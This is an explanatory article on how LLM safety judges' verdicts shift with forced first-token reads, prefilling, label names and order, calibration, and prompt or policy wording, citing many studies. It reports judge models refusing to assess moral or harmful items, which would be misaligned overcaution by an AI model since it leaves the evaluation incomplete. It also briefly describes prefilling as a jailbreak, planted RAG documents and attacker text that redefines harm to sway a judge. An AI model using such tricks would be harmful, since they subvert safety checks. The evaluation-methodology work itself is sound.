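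*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that written answers were also steadier when the options were reordered, at least for models with a high mismatch rate. Google's Gemma 7B had the highest mismatch rate, 56.8%. Its MMLU score was 50.8% using its written answers and 30.2% using the forced read. For Mistral 7B, which had a mismatch rate of 10.2%, the two methods were about equally steady.

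Some models put formatting or repeated text before the verdict. Llama 2 models began with a space token, and Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:" before giving a letter. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the results slightly steadier, though still less steady than the text answers. Similarly, a harm judge that writes its digit in bold produces an asterisk first and the verdict immediately after. A low verdict-first rate can therefore mean that the judge formats its answers oddly or that it reasons before answering, and reading a few full outputs will show which.

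All these models are now old, but the Qwen3 results show that newer small models can behave the same way. A model's rate in one study also doesn't predict its rate in another. Llama-3.1-8B began with a verdict on 99.8% of JudgeBench pairs, but in a 2025 multiple-choice test it began with a valid option on 9.5% of MMLU questions.

### Writing the start of the answer for the model

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) report the 9.5% figure in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, where they also test a remedy. They start the model's turn with the phrase "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the next token. The technique started as a jailbreak, in which an attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there.

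Across eight open models and 14 benchmarks, the prefill raised the average accuracy of the forced read for every model, by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. Adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options gave smaller and less consistent gains. The prefill's effect on the share of valid first tokens varied a lot. On MMLU, the share rose from 9.5% to 99.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 27.6% to 61.9% for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 10.7% to 41.2% for Phi-4. On a set of questions about social situations, it fell slightly for Mistral-Nemo, from 56.5% to 53.9%.

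Prefilling also reduces a subtler error, in which the first token looks like a verdict but isn't one. Cappelletti and colleagues point out that an answer beginning "A possible answer could be C" has a valid option as its first token, but the "A" is only an article. With harm labels, a "1" can open a numbered list of considerations. "No" can open "No harmful content appears here", which a program would record as harmful if its template, like the one in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, uses YES for harmless. After a prefill such as "My verdict is:", a digit is much more likely to be the verdict.

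More recently, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) had Claude models compare lists of features that different interpretability tools had found in a text and choose the list that described the text more completely. Without a prefill, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred one tool's lists in 83.1% of comparisons, but with a prefill the figure fell to 49.1%, about chance. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, prefilling raised the figure from 62.7% to 82.7%.

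This test had no human labels, so it can't show which setting made either judge more accurate, but it does show that a prefill can completely change a study's result. The cause of Sonnet's drop is unclear. Because the lists appeared in random order, a program that recorded a fixed default after failed requests would also have produced a result of about 50%.

Prefilling is also becoming harder to use on commercial models. Anthropic's older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends it for skipping preambles and enforcing formats. According to Anthropic's current API reference page, *Create a Message*, only some models support prefilling, and the others return an error. Users can request output in a fixed JSON structure instead.

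Where prefilling works, it raises the verdict-first rate by making a verdict token the natural next word, but the model still answers without writing out any reasoning. If it needed several sentences to reach an answer, its prefilled verdict could depend on position or label just as much as one from an ordinary forced read. Villuri and colleagues call prefilling a plausible remedy but did not test it. One check would be to compare prefilled verdicts with fully written ones on a sample of the same items.

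### When there is no verdict to read

Letting the judge write its answer avoids these problems, but then some items may end without a verdict. One cause is malformed output. A judge told to give a single character can still write "Harmful" when the program expects "1", or explain that the answer depends on context and give no verdict. A better parser can fix only the first case.

A judge can also run out of tokens. Users can easily cause this by accident with a reasoning model, because a limit of ten tokens seems like more than enough for a single digit. On Anthropic's interface, reasoning tokens count towards the output limit, and any reasoning budget that users set must be at least 1,024 tokens. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the answer is empty or cut short.

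Raising the token limit doesn't always produce a verdict. In the study by Villuri and colleagues, a second attempt with a 1,500-token limit produced a verdict in 95% of the unresolved cases for Qwen3-8B but in only 54% for Qwen3-1.7B, which often kept writing until it hit the limit. In all, 88 presentations never received a verdict, and the researchers excluded them from both methods' results. These missing items were not a random sample, because every one belonged to a pair on which the judge had not begun with a verdict.

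The third cause matters most for harm, because a judge may refuse to assess the texts that most need flagging. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that the 7B Llama 2 model refused every question in MMLU's moral-scenarios subject. The forced read still returned an option for each question, so a table of forced reads would have hidden the refusals. Llama 2 was unusually prone to refusing, but the rate differed by model size. In the same study, the 7B version refused about half of the opinion questions and the 70B version less than a tenth.

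Current services can still refuse requests. Anthropic's interface has an optional setting that sends a request to a substitute model when the first one declines it for policy reasons. In an evaluation, a different judge with different error rates could therefore assess the most dangerous texts, so anyone who uses the setting should record which model gave each verdict.

### How missing verdicts change a harm rate

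Suppose a judge assesses 1,000 responses and returns a verdict on 940 of them, calling 47 harmful. Every verdict is correct, but the judge tends to refuse the worst texts, so people who read the 60 responses without a verdict find 30 of them harmful. The true harm rate is then 77 in 1,000.

| Treatment of the 60 missing items | Calculation | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 47 / 940 | 5.0% |
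| Count them as safe | 47 / 1,000 | 4.7% |
| Retry, recover 40 (14 harmful), drop the last 20 | 61 / 980 | 6.2% |
| Count them as harmful | 107 / 1,000 | 10.7% |
| Have people read them | 77 / 1,000 | 7.7% |

Dropping the items assumes that they resemble the rest, but here half of them are harmful, compared with 5% of the others. The error can reverse a comparison between models. If a second model produced 60 harmful responses in 1,000 and the judge returned a correct verdict on all 1,000, its measured rate would be 6.0%. The first model would look safer at 5.0%, although its true rate is 7.7%.

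Retrying helps only if something changes between attempts. Repeatedly sampling a single token at temperature 1 until the judge gives a bare digit only reproduces the forced read, because "1" and "0" appear in proportion to their probabilities. A longer token limit gives the judge a chance to finish its answer.

Published studies handle missing verdicts differently. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), in which models rated blame and responsibility on a four-step scale, drops the 1.51% of answers that contain no usable label. It also reports each model's share of usable answers and warns against assessing a model by its agreement score alone if it seldom gives a usable answer. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), which tests whether a planted document can make a system give a false answer, counts refusals and unparseable outputs as failed attacks. In a harm benchmark, the same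 rule would count every unreadable verdict as safe. The judge in that study wasn't zero-shot, because its prompt included worked examples.

In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) reviewed 24 papers on language-model judges and found that the papers almost never present how they treat invalid answers and refusals as a deliberate choice. They argue that each treatment answers a different question. In their invented example, a person and a judge each mark 100 items as meeting a criterion, not meeting it or impossible to assess. Excluding every item that either couldn't assess leaves 70 items and an accuracy of 71.4%. Accuracy is 70.0% if "impossible to assess" counts as "not met", and 60.0% if it is kept as a third answer.

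The first figure describes the judge's performance when both sides commit to an answer. This is useful if someone else will handle the remaining responses, but it is incomplete for a harm benchmark that has to cover every response. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting the rate of missing verdicts alongside the score and stating how the score treats them. Readers can then work out the limits of the harm rate. In the example, if the judge's other verdicts are right, the harm rate is between 4.7% (if every missing item is safe) and 10.7% (if every missing item is harmful).

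Even a few missing verdicts can matter when harm is rare. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the human annotator found 22 harmful responses from Llama-2 and 26 from Llama-3, out of 520 each. If 1.5% of verdicts had been missing, as in the blame study, about eight responses per model would have had no verdict, twice the difference between the two harmful counts.

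## How the names and order of the labels move the verdict

A judge's verdict depends partly on the names of the labels and their order. The judge may have a label prior, which is a tendency to favour "yes" over "no", "A" over "B" or the last option over the first, whatever text it is judging.

A simple way to model it uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's. In a forced read, the log-odds are the gap between the two logits. The model splits that gap into two parts:

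log-odds of "unsafe" = evidence from the text + label prior

Suppose the text contributes −0.44, which points towards "safe", but the judge leans towards "unsafe" by 0.85. The log-odds are then 0.41, which is a probability of 0.60, and the judge prints "unsafe". If the text had contributed −3, the same leaning would have left the verdict at "safe". A label prior therefore changes only the verdicts where the text's evidence is weaker than the leaning, and a benchmark full of obvious cases can hide it. (In a real judge the leaning may also vary from text to text, so this is an approximation.)

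A model leans toward some labels partly because their words are more common. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-3 sort texts into 14 equally frequent topics, and it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Worked examples in a prompt add further leanings, which *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) measures in judges. These don't arise in zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples.

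### Exchanging the letters

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measures this effect on harm verdicts most directly. The judges chose between (A), flag the content as unsafe, and (B), do not flag it, and gave the letter in JSON. Hu then swapped the letters for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three sets of about 200 items each, roughly half of them harmful. Two of the sets, XSTest and WildGuard, contain user requests. The harmless requests in XSTest sound dangerous, and WildGuard includes jailbreaks. Each cell in the table gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

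| Judge | Requests | A = flag | B = flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | 68% / 21% | 36% / 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 21% / 0% | 16% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildGuard | 12% / 27% | 6% / 33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | XSTest | 34% / 0% | 14% / 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | WildGuard | 25% / 12% | 6% / 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | XSTest | 9% / 16% | 5% / 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | WildGuard | 5% / 33% | 31% / 9% |

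The exchange had its largest effect on the third set, which tests judgments about the morality of described actions. Before the exchange, OLMo flagged 3% of the acceptable actions and missed 80% of the immoral ones. Afterward, it flagged 73% and missed 2%. In four of the 12 combinations of model and set, the exchange switched the model's main error between false flags and misses, while rewording the instructions did so in one.

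On WildGuard, swapping the letters hardly changed balanced accuracy for Gemma (81.5% and 82%) or OLMo (81% and 80%). Both judges remained about equally good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The swap mainly changed how readily they flagged requests, which can still badly distort a measured harm rate. If 10% of a set of requests were harmful and OLMo kept its WildGuard error rates, it would flag 11% of the set with one assignment of letters and 37% with the other.

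Exchanging the letters also raised Llama's balanced accuracy on XSTest from 51.5%, barely better than guessing, to 82%. In Hu's main results, Llama ranks last of five models and flags 85% of harmless content, but those results use only the version in which A means "flag". Keeping the letters fixed gives every model the same prompt but doesn't correct for differences in their label priors.

Hu attributes the reversals to position. But exchanging the letters probably also changed which option came first, so a preference for a letter could explain the reversals equally well.

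All four models date from 2024, and there seems to be no equivalent test of harm verdicts from the newest large models. The nearest recent evidence is *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how readily models defer to users. It found that changing which letter stood for which verdict made no difference. The order of the options had a clear effect in only 20 of 90 conditions, mostly with GPT-5-mini. That model favoured the last option by 23.3 percentage points in yes/no questions, but the first by 15.8 points when it restated its answer openly. A new model may well have no serious order effect, but results from its maker's other models, or from the same model in another format, are poor evidence of that.

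### What "yes" means

"Yes" means harmful in some yes/no prompts and harmless in others, so a judge's bias towards one word can change its verdict on the same text. Suppose a judge is biased towards "no" by 1 in log-odds, and a text contributes 0.5 towards harmful. If "yes" means harmful, the log-odds of harmful are 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is a probability of 0.38. If "yes" means harmless, the bias adds to the evidence, and the log-odds are 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is a probability of 0.82.

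Models can lean towards "yes" or "no", at least in tasks other than judging harm. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for the human habit of agreeing with whatever a survey asks and found that models instead favoured "no", even when "no" meant agreement. Replacing A/B labels with yes/no in English raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. But in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

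No published study seems to have tested the same harm prompt with "yes" meaning harmful and then with "yes" meaning harmless. *When Safety Speaks a Language* uses "yes" for harmless, and its prompt works reasonably well. The majority verdict of three judges matched human labels on about 94% of a sample of responses. That result doesn't show whether the prompt would have done better or worse with "yes" for harmful.

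*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that a model's bias toward "yes" or "no" can have several causes. Ten frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered questions about moral dilemmas in 1.35 million calls. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed it, with either "yes" or "no" printed first. A model with a consistent view of an action should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. If it answers "no" to both, something other than that view is affecting its answers. Reversing the printed order shows how much of the effect comes from position.

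With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total pull of −0.91 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also with reasoning off, looked almost unbiased by the same measure, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced yes and no with A and B, and varied the letters, the order and the question independently, Luna had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict itself. It tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, whichever label meant agreement. The pull also appeared with other labels, including 1 and 2.

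A harm judge with the same tendency would lean towards "harmful" when asked "Is this harmful?" and towards "harmless" when asked "Is this harmless?" Changing the labels to digits wouldn't remove this bias. Huang's questions concerned moral dilemmas, so the size of the effect on harm verdicts is unknown.

In the dilemmas too, leanings mattered most in close cases. When a model strongly favored one answer, both forms of the question gave the same verdict. The gap between the two forms appeared when the model was nearly evenly split. Gemini 3 Flash was close to evenly split on only three of 18 dilemmas, so its small average bias hid two large leanings in opposite directions. A harm judge that looks unbiased on clear-cut requests could still lean strongly on ambiguous ones.

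### Correcting with an empty text

The usual correction, contextual calibration, estimates the label prior by replacing the text to be judged with a string that has no content. Zhao and colleagues introduced it for GPT-3. When they replaced a review with "N/A" in a prompt asking whether it was positive, the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They averaged the probabilities from "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string to make the estimate less dependent on one string.

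For a harm judge, the calculation goes like this:

1. Run the prompt with empty content. Suppose the judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.70. The odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33.
2. Run the prompt with the real text. Suppose "unsafe" now gets 0.60, so the odds are 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5.
3. Divide the second odds by the first: 1.5 / 2.33 = 0.64.
4. Turn the result back into a probability: 0.64 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.39.

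The verdict changes from unsafe to safe. In log-odds, 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, which is the evidence from the text in the earlier example.

The correction amounts to moving the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.70. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) expresses contextual calibration and several related methods as one rule, which gives an item the positive label if its log-odds exceed a reference point. The methods differ in how they choose that point. The correction doesn't change the order of the items from least to most suspicious, so a judge whose scores hardly respond to the text remains useless, just as no single cut-off could fix a pairwise judge that always picks the first slot.

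In Zhao and colleagues' tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3, mostly with worked examples in the prompt, contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The tests used tasks such as sorting topics, where an empty text belongs to no class. In harm judging, however, an empty text is correctly classed as harmless, so a judge that confidently calls it safe may simply be right.

Treating a model's answer to a blank request as bias can seriously distort its verdicts. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried the correction on fine-tuned classifiers in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. When the user's request was a single space, the classifier WildGuard gave "safe" a probability of 99.5%. After the correction, a request passes only if its original score was above 99.5% safe. One that originally scored 98% would drop to about 20% and be flagged.

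Liu and colleagues measured the effect as calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. For requests, the correction slightly reduced the error for five of six classifiers but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard's error fell almost to zero on two sets of only harmful requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on a mixed set from OpenAI, as one would expect if the correction made WildGuard call nearly everything unsafe.

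When the classifiers judged responses, the correction made seven of nine worse. The error of one, MD-Judge, rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. A prompt with both a request and a response has no obvious empty version. If both are blank, they match, and the model may treat the match as meaningful. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a model that leaned towards yes when asked whether the sentence "N/A" answered the question "N/A". Blanking only the response would make the estimated "prior" depend heavily on the request. Llama Guard 3 gave an empty response a 62.9% chance of being safe after a safe request but only 16.4% after an unsafe one.

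These results come from classifiers trained on harm labels, and a zero-shot judge may respond differently to a blank text. The objection that a blank text really is harmless applies to both kinds of model. A small set of human-labelled items is a safer basis for moving the cut-off. The blank prompt is more useful as a quick check, because a judge that labels an empty text unsafe has a bias that needs investigating.

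### Swapping and averaging

A second correction runs the judge twice on the real text, swapping the labels between runs, and averages the two log-odds for "harmful". If the probability of "harmful" is 0.70 when A means harmful and 0.40 when B does, the log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41. Their mean is 0.22, which corresponds to a probability of 0.55. Half the difference between them, 0.63, estimates the bias towards A in log-odds.

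If A always comes first, averaging two runs with the verdicts swapped between A and B cancels the effects of letter and position together, provided that both effects are about the same size in each run. Separating the two effects takes four runs, one for each combination of letter and position. Even two runs double the computation needed to read the prompt, although the judge still writes only one token each time.

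Averaging works less well without access to probabilities, because two opposite verdicts tie. In Hu's test on described actions, OLMo's error rates imply that it gave opposite verdicts on at least 70% of the acceptable actions and 78% of the immoral ones. Sending every tie to a person would then mean that people judge most of the actions. When a judge produces few ties, they are an easy way to find borderline cases.

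Swapping the labels can't cancel a bias toward the affirmative verdict, because "Is this harmful?" proposes the same verdict both times. The program would also have to ask "Is this harmless?" and reverse the answer before averaging. This assumes that the judge treats the two questions as exact opposites, which it may not do for a mildly unpleasant text. Huang also tried removing the labels. Models stated their decisions in their own words, and two judges from different model families then labelled these statements, agreeing on 99.3% of the decisions. This avoids the label prior in the original answer but gives up the one-token verdict.

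### Digits, words and the judge's own idea of harm

Besides favouring a word or a position, a judge may apply the standard for "unsafe" that it learned in training, even when the prompt defines the word differently. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges for this. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were fine-tuned classifiers. The main tests used 779 human-written requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean and 194 in English, along with model responses to them. Another 1,000 responses came from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark of compliance with unsafe requests.

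The judges answered "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE" at temperature 0, in five runs. The original definition covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate, and generally excluded neutral information. For the two main datasets, people had labelled each item's topic and severity as well as its safety, so the researchers could derive the correct verdict under a different definition without new labels.

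One altered definition, Definition A, made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other, Definition B, made any mention of the listed topics unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. SORRY-Bench uses different categories, so its altered definitions changed which of those counted as unsafe. On the four-language requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%.

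Removing the definition changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points on any dataset. The original definition was close to the standards the models had already learned, so high agreement with human labels under that definition is weak evidence that a judge is following the prompt.

The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it didn't conflict with those standards. When told that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most scored above 95% on texts about sports and other everyday subjects. Harmful requests were harder to judge. These requests all counted as safe under the sports rule, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small Cohere model, still misjudged 15% to 45% of them.

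Alloula and colleagues then removed every mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the texts into categories 1 and 2. This more than doubled how far the judges followed the altered definitions on the four-language requests. The table gives the judges' average balanced accuracy in percent, first with the word labels and then with the digits.

| What the judges assessed | Original definition | Definition A | Definition B |
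|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, four languages | 67.2 / 68.1 | 57.5 / 68.1 | 54.1 / 55.9 |
| Responses, four languages | 72.6 / 70.8 | 68.9 / 69.3 | 68.4 / 49.4 |
| Requests, English | 66.4 / 67.5 | 62.5 / 64.3 | 63.4 / 62.9 |
| Responses, English | 65.7 / 63.8 | 66.8 / 69.0 | 62.1 / 69.4 |
| Responses, SORRY-Bench | 78.2 / 78.1 | 80.2 / 82.7 | 73.2 / 76.9 |

With the original definition, digit labels changed the score by less than two points in either direction. With the altered definitions, they raised it in eight of ten comparisons, but in one they lowered it from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing.

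The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of digits, because the category prompt also rewrote the policy. It stated what belonged in categories 1 and 2 for each topic, whereas the safety prompt described severity levels. A prompt that still asks "Is this unsafe?" but requests 1 instead of "unsafe" would still invoke the judge's learned standard, and might bring little benefit. A clean test would change only the labels. It would also swap 1 and 2, since category 1 was always the harmful one here and a judge can favor one digit regardless of the content.

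These results give no reason to prefer digits on accuracy when a judge applies an ordinary definition of harm, though digits may still be easier to parse. For a policy that departs from the usual standard, neutral categories with explicit rules are worth trying. The important test items are those on which the two disagree, because a judge that ignores the custom policy will still do well on the rest. The choice of model matters too, since GPT-5.2 was consistently among the judges that adapted most and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among those that adapted least. More adaptable judges were not reliably more or less accurate.

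Alloula and colleagues warn that a judge that adapts more easily is also more vulnerable to incorrect or irrelevant information. Their results only partly support this. Explaining recent slang and events to the judges raised their average F1 score (which combines precision with the share of harmful items caught) by 0.06 on the English requests, while irrelevant explanations hardly affected most judges. They didn't test deliberately false explanations, which are the greater worry in a harm benchmark because the text being judged may come from an attacker and could include its own account of what belongs in category 2.

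## How the wording of the instructions moves the verdict

Even with the labels and their order fixed, the rest of a judge prompt can be worded in many ways. In one experiment, two prompts that defined harm identically gave harm rates that differed by a factor of nearly three, though they should have produced the same verdicts.

### Twelve prompts with one definition of harm

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 judge prompts that all defined a response as harmful if it gave specific, actionable information that enabled the behaviour in the request. Half the prompts had the judge assess the response claim by claim, and the other half had it give one overall assessment. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

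Six models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response with each judge prompt at temperature 0. The last column of the table compares only prompts with the same structure and persona. Zhang worked from unrounded rates.

| Model that wrote the responses | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate | Largest shift from rewording alone |
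|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

DeepSeek V3's harm rate differed by 20 points between two prompts that both asked an expert to go through the response claim by claim. The prompt that described the judge as "an expert in AI safety assessment" produced a harm rate of 13.3%, while the one that described it as "a seasoned content safety specialist" produced 33.3%. The deliberate differences between prompts mattered much less. On average, switching from claim-by-claim to overall assessment raised the harm rate by about three points, and dropping the persona raised it by 1.5.

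It isn't clear which words made the judge stricter. The third wording gave DeepSeek V3 its highest rate in all four combinations, including the two with no persona. One of those two system messages reads "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric." The paper prints only the system messages, and the user messages share a structure but may also differ in wording. If the third set of user messages has a phrase in common, that phrase would explain the pattern better than the word "seasoned" does.

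Copyright requests account for most of the movement. The harm rate for the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, compared with 5.4 for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological harm, 3.5 for cybercrime and 3.1 for other illegal activity. Even if the other 300 requests had all moved together, they would have contributed less than three points of the roughly 12-point shift in the overall rate. This is a rough estimate, because the average rates in Zhang's tables for categories and for models don't quite match. The definition of harm may partly explain the difference, since "actionable information" is a natural test for bomb-making instructions but is hard to apply to a verse of a copyrighted song.

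A small range doesn't always show that the wording has little effect, either. The rate for harassment didn't change, but only because the judge labeled no response to any of the 25 harassment requests as harmful under any prompt. For illegal activity, the range of 3.1 points is nearly as large as the average rate of 3.4%.

Rankings of the six models changed less than the rates did, because stricter wording tends to raise most models' rates together. Zhang compares rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average between prompts was 0.89, so roughly one of the 15 pairs of models changed places. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harm rate under every prompt. GLM-5 and Sonnet were the hardest to separate. GLM-5 looked more dangerous under all six claim-by-claim prompts, but the order of the two varied across the other six.

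Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so the study can't show whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth. The judge also returned JSON containing both a verdict and a rationale, so the effect of wording on one-token verdicts could be larger or smaller.

In a second experiment with three judge models, GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of responses and Sonnet flagged 7.9%, but the gap probably came from the prompts. GLM-5 received all the third wordings, while Sonnet received only first and second wordings. In the main experiment, Sonnet flagged about 17% with the third wordings. The second experiment therefore doesn't settle how far the results depend on the judge.

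### Separating wording from jitter

Some verdicts change when the same judge receives the identical prompt again, even under greedy decoding. Jitter is the share of verdicts that change this way. It occurs because a hosted model's arithmetic can vary slightly between runs, and a tiny rounding difference can change a close verdict.

Many verdicts can change when a judge is rerun with the same instructions. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0, showing it each pair in both orders. An unchanged rerun altered the outcome (a win, a loss or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point, because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

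This was a quality comparison with many close calls, so the 21.2% doesn't carry over to harm verdicts. The cancelling probably still happens with harm verdicts, so jitter is unlikely to explain DeepSeek V3's 20-point shift, though it could explain much of GPT-4.1's two-point shift. In Yorke's tests, jitter was only 2.0% to 7.0% when the judge returned a label without reasoning first. That is encouraging for one-token verdicts, although some of those prompts also dropped other instructions.

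A study of individual verdicts needs to measure jitter and subtract it. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reports that a judge of conversations gave the same verdict in 92% of cases after a change of prompt. Without an unchanged rerun, there is no way to tell how much of the other 8% came from the new prompt. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, make the subtraction explicit:

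excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − jitter

If a rewrite changes 14.1% of verdicts and an unchanged rerun changes 5.0%, the excess flip rate is 9.1%.

The excess flip rate can miss a real shift in a judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge calls a borderline text unsafe in half its runs, so two runs of the same prompt disagree half the time. If a rewording raises the chance of "unsafe" to 80%, a run of the original prompt and a run of the reworded one still disagree with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The excess flip rate is therefore zero, even though the judge has become much stricter. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, guard against this by not interpreting results when a judge agrees with its own reruns less than 90% of the time. Comparing how often the judge answers "unsafe" under each wording would show the shift directly.

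*JudgeSense* also provides the closest evidence on one-word verdicts, although its judges checked facts, not harm. They answered YES or NO to different wordings of the same question, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Across 24 judges, verdicts agreed on average 5.7 percentage points less often between two wordings than between reruns of the same wording. The gap was about one point for the steadiest judges and 14 for Magistral Small.

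### Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning

Weng and colleagues tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions, along with a six-point safety policy, and returned SAFE or UNSAFE in JSON with a short rationale. A separate model rewrote the policy, and three people checked each rewrite on six aspects, including the strength of its obligations, its exceptions and its default verdict in doubtful cases. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six aspects unchanged.

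Three kinds of rewrite met this standard. One changed the grammar, one replaced words with synonyms, and one moved the exceptions to the front. For example, the original policy might contain the rule "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The exceptions-first version states first that sharing with verified authorization is acceptable, and then that sharing without it is a violation.

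Other rewrites deliberately changed the meaning. One weakened "must not" to "should avoid", and a larger change replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same six points. In the table, the middle columns show excess flip rates, and the last column shows all flips, including jitter.

| Judge | Jitter | Grammar | Synonyms | Exceptions first | "Should avoid" | Strict to lenient, all flips |
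|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | −2.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 6.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions to the front changed more verdicts than the other equivalent rewrites for three of the four smaller judges, with an excess of up to 9.1%. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 judged an agent's republishing of a public-health article on a blog safe in all three runs with the original policy, but unsafe when the exceptions came first, on the grounds that the agent hadn't verified its authorisation to use the text. The exceptions-first version may not be perfectly equivalent, since it states outright that authorised sharing is acceptable, which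 the original only implies. The grammar rewrite doesn't have this problem, and Gemini's excess with it was even larger, at 10.4%.

An excess flip rate applies only to the judge, policy and time tested. When Weng and colleagues later repeated the test, the exceptions-first excess for DeepSeek V3.2 was 9.5%, close to the original result, but Gemini's grammar excess had fallen to 2.1%. They suspect that providers had updated some of the models. Using a second policy changed how the judges ranked. The average excess across the three equivalent rewrites rose from 1.1% to 6.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and fell from 3.6% to 0.5% for Haiku.

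Another rewrite, which described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour, pushed verdicts towards SAFE for GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini. Only the result for GPT-5.4-mini would remain significant after correcting for testing four judges. Weng and colleagues don't count this rewrite as equivalent, because it can change which verdict the policy favours when the evidence is incomplete. GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate here was only 0.5%, so a low excess flip rate can hide a consistent shift in one direction. Adding irrelevant version numbers and review dates to the policy pushed verdicts the other way, with 35 of the 43 resulting flips across the four smaller judges going from SAFE to UNSAFE.

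### Can judges tell a real change from a cosmetic one?

In Weng and colleagues' tests, switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed between three times (Gemini) and 20 times (GPT-5.4-mini) as many verdicts as the most disruptive equivalent rewrite, after subtracting jitter. Of the smaller judges' 398 flips, 397 went from UNSAFE to SAFE. For large changes, these results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength" and can't tell the two apart.

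Their conclusion holds up better for small changes. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" changes the meaning, yet its excess flip rates are about as large as those for the equivalent rewrites. For DeepSeek V3.2, moving the exceptions had a much larger effect than weakening the obligation. So if a team softens a single clause and 5% of verdicts change, it can't assume that the softer meaning was the cause.

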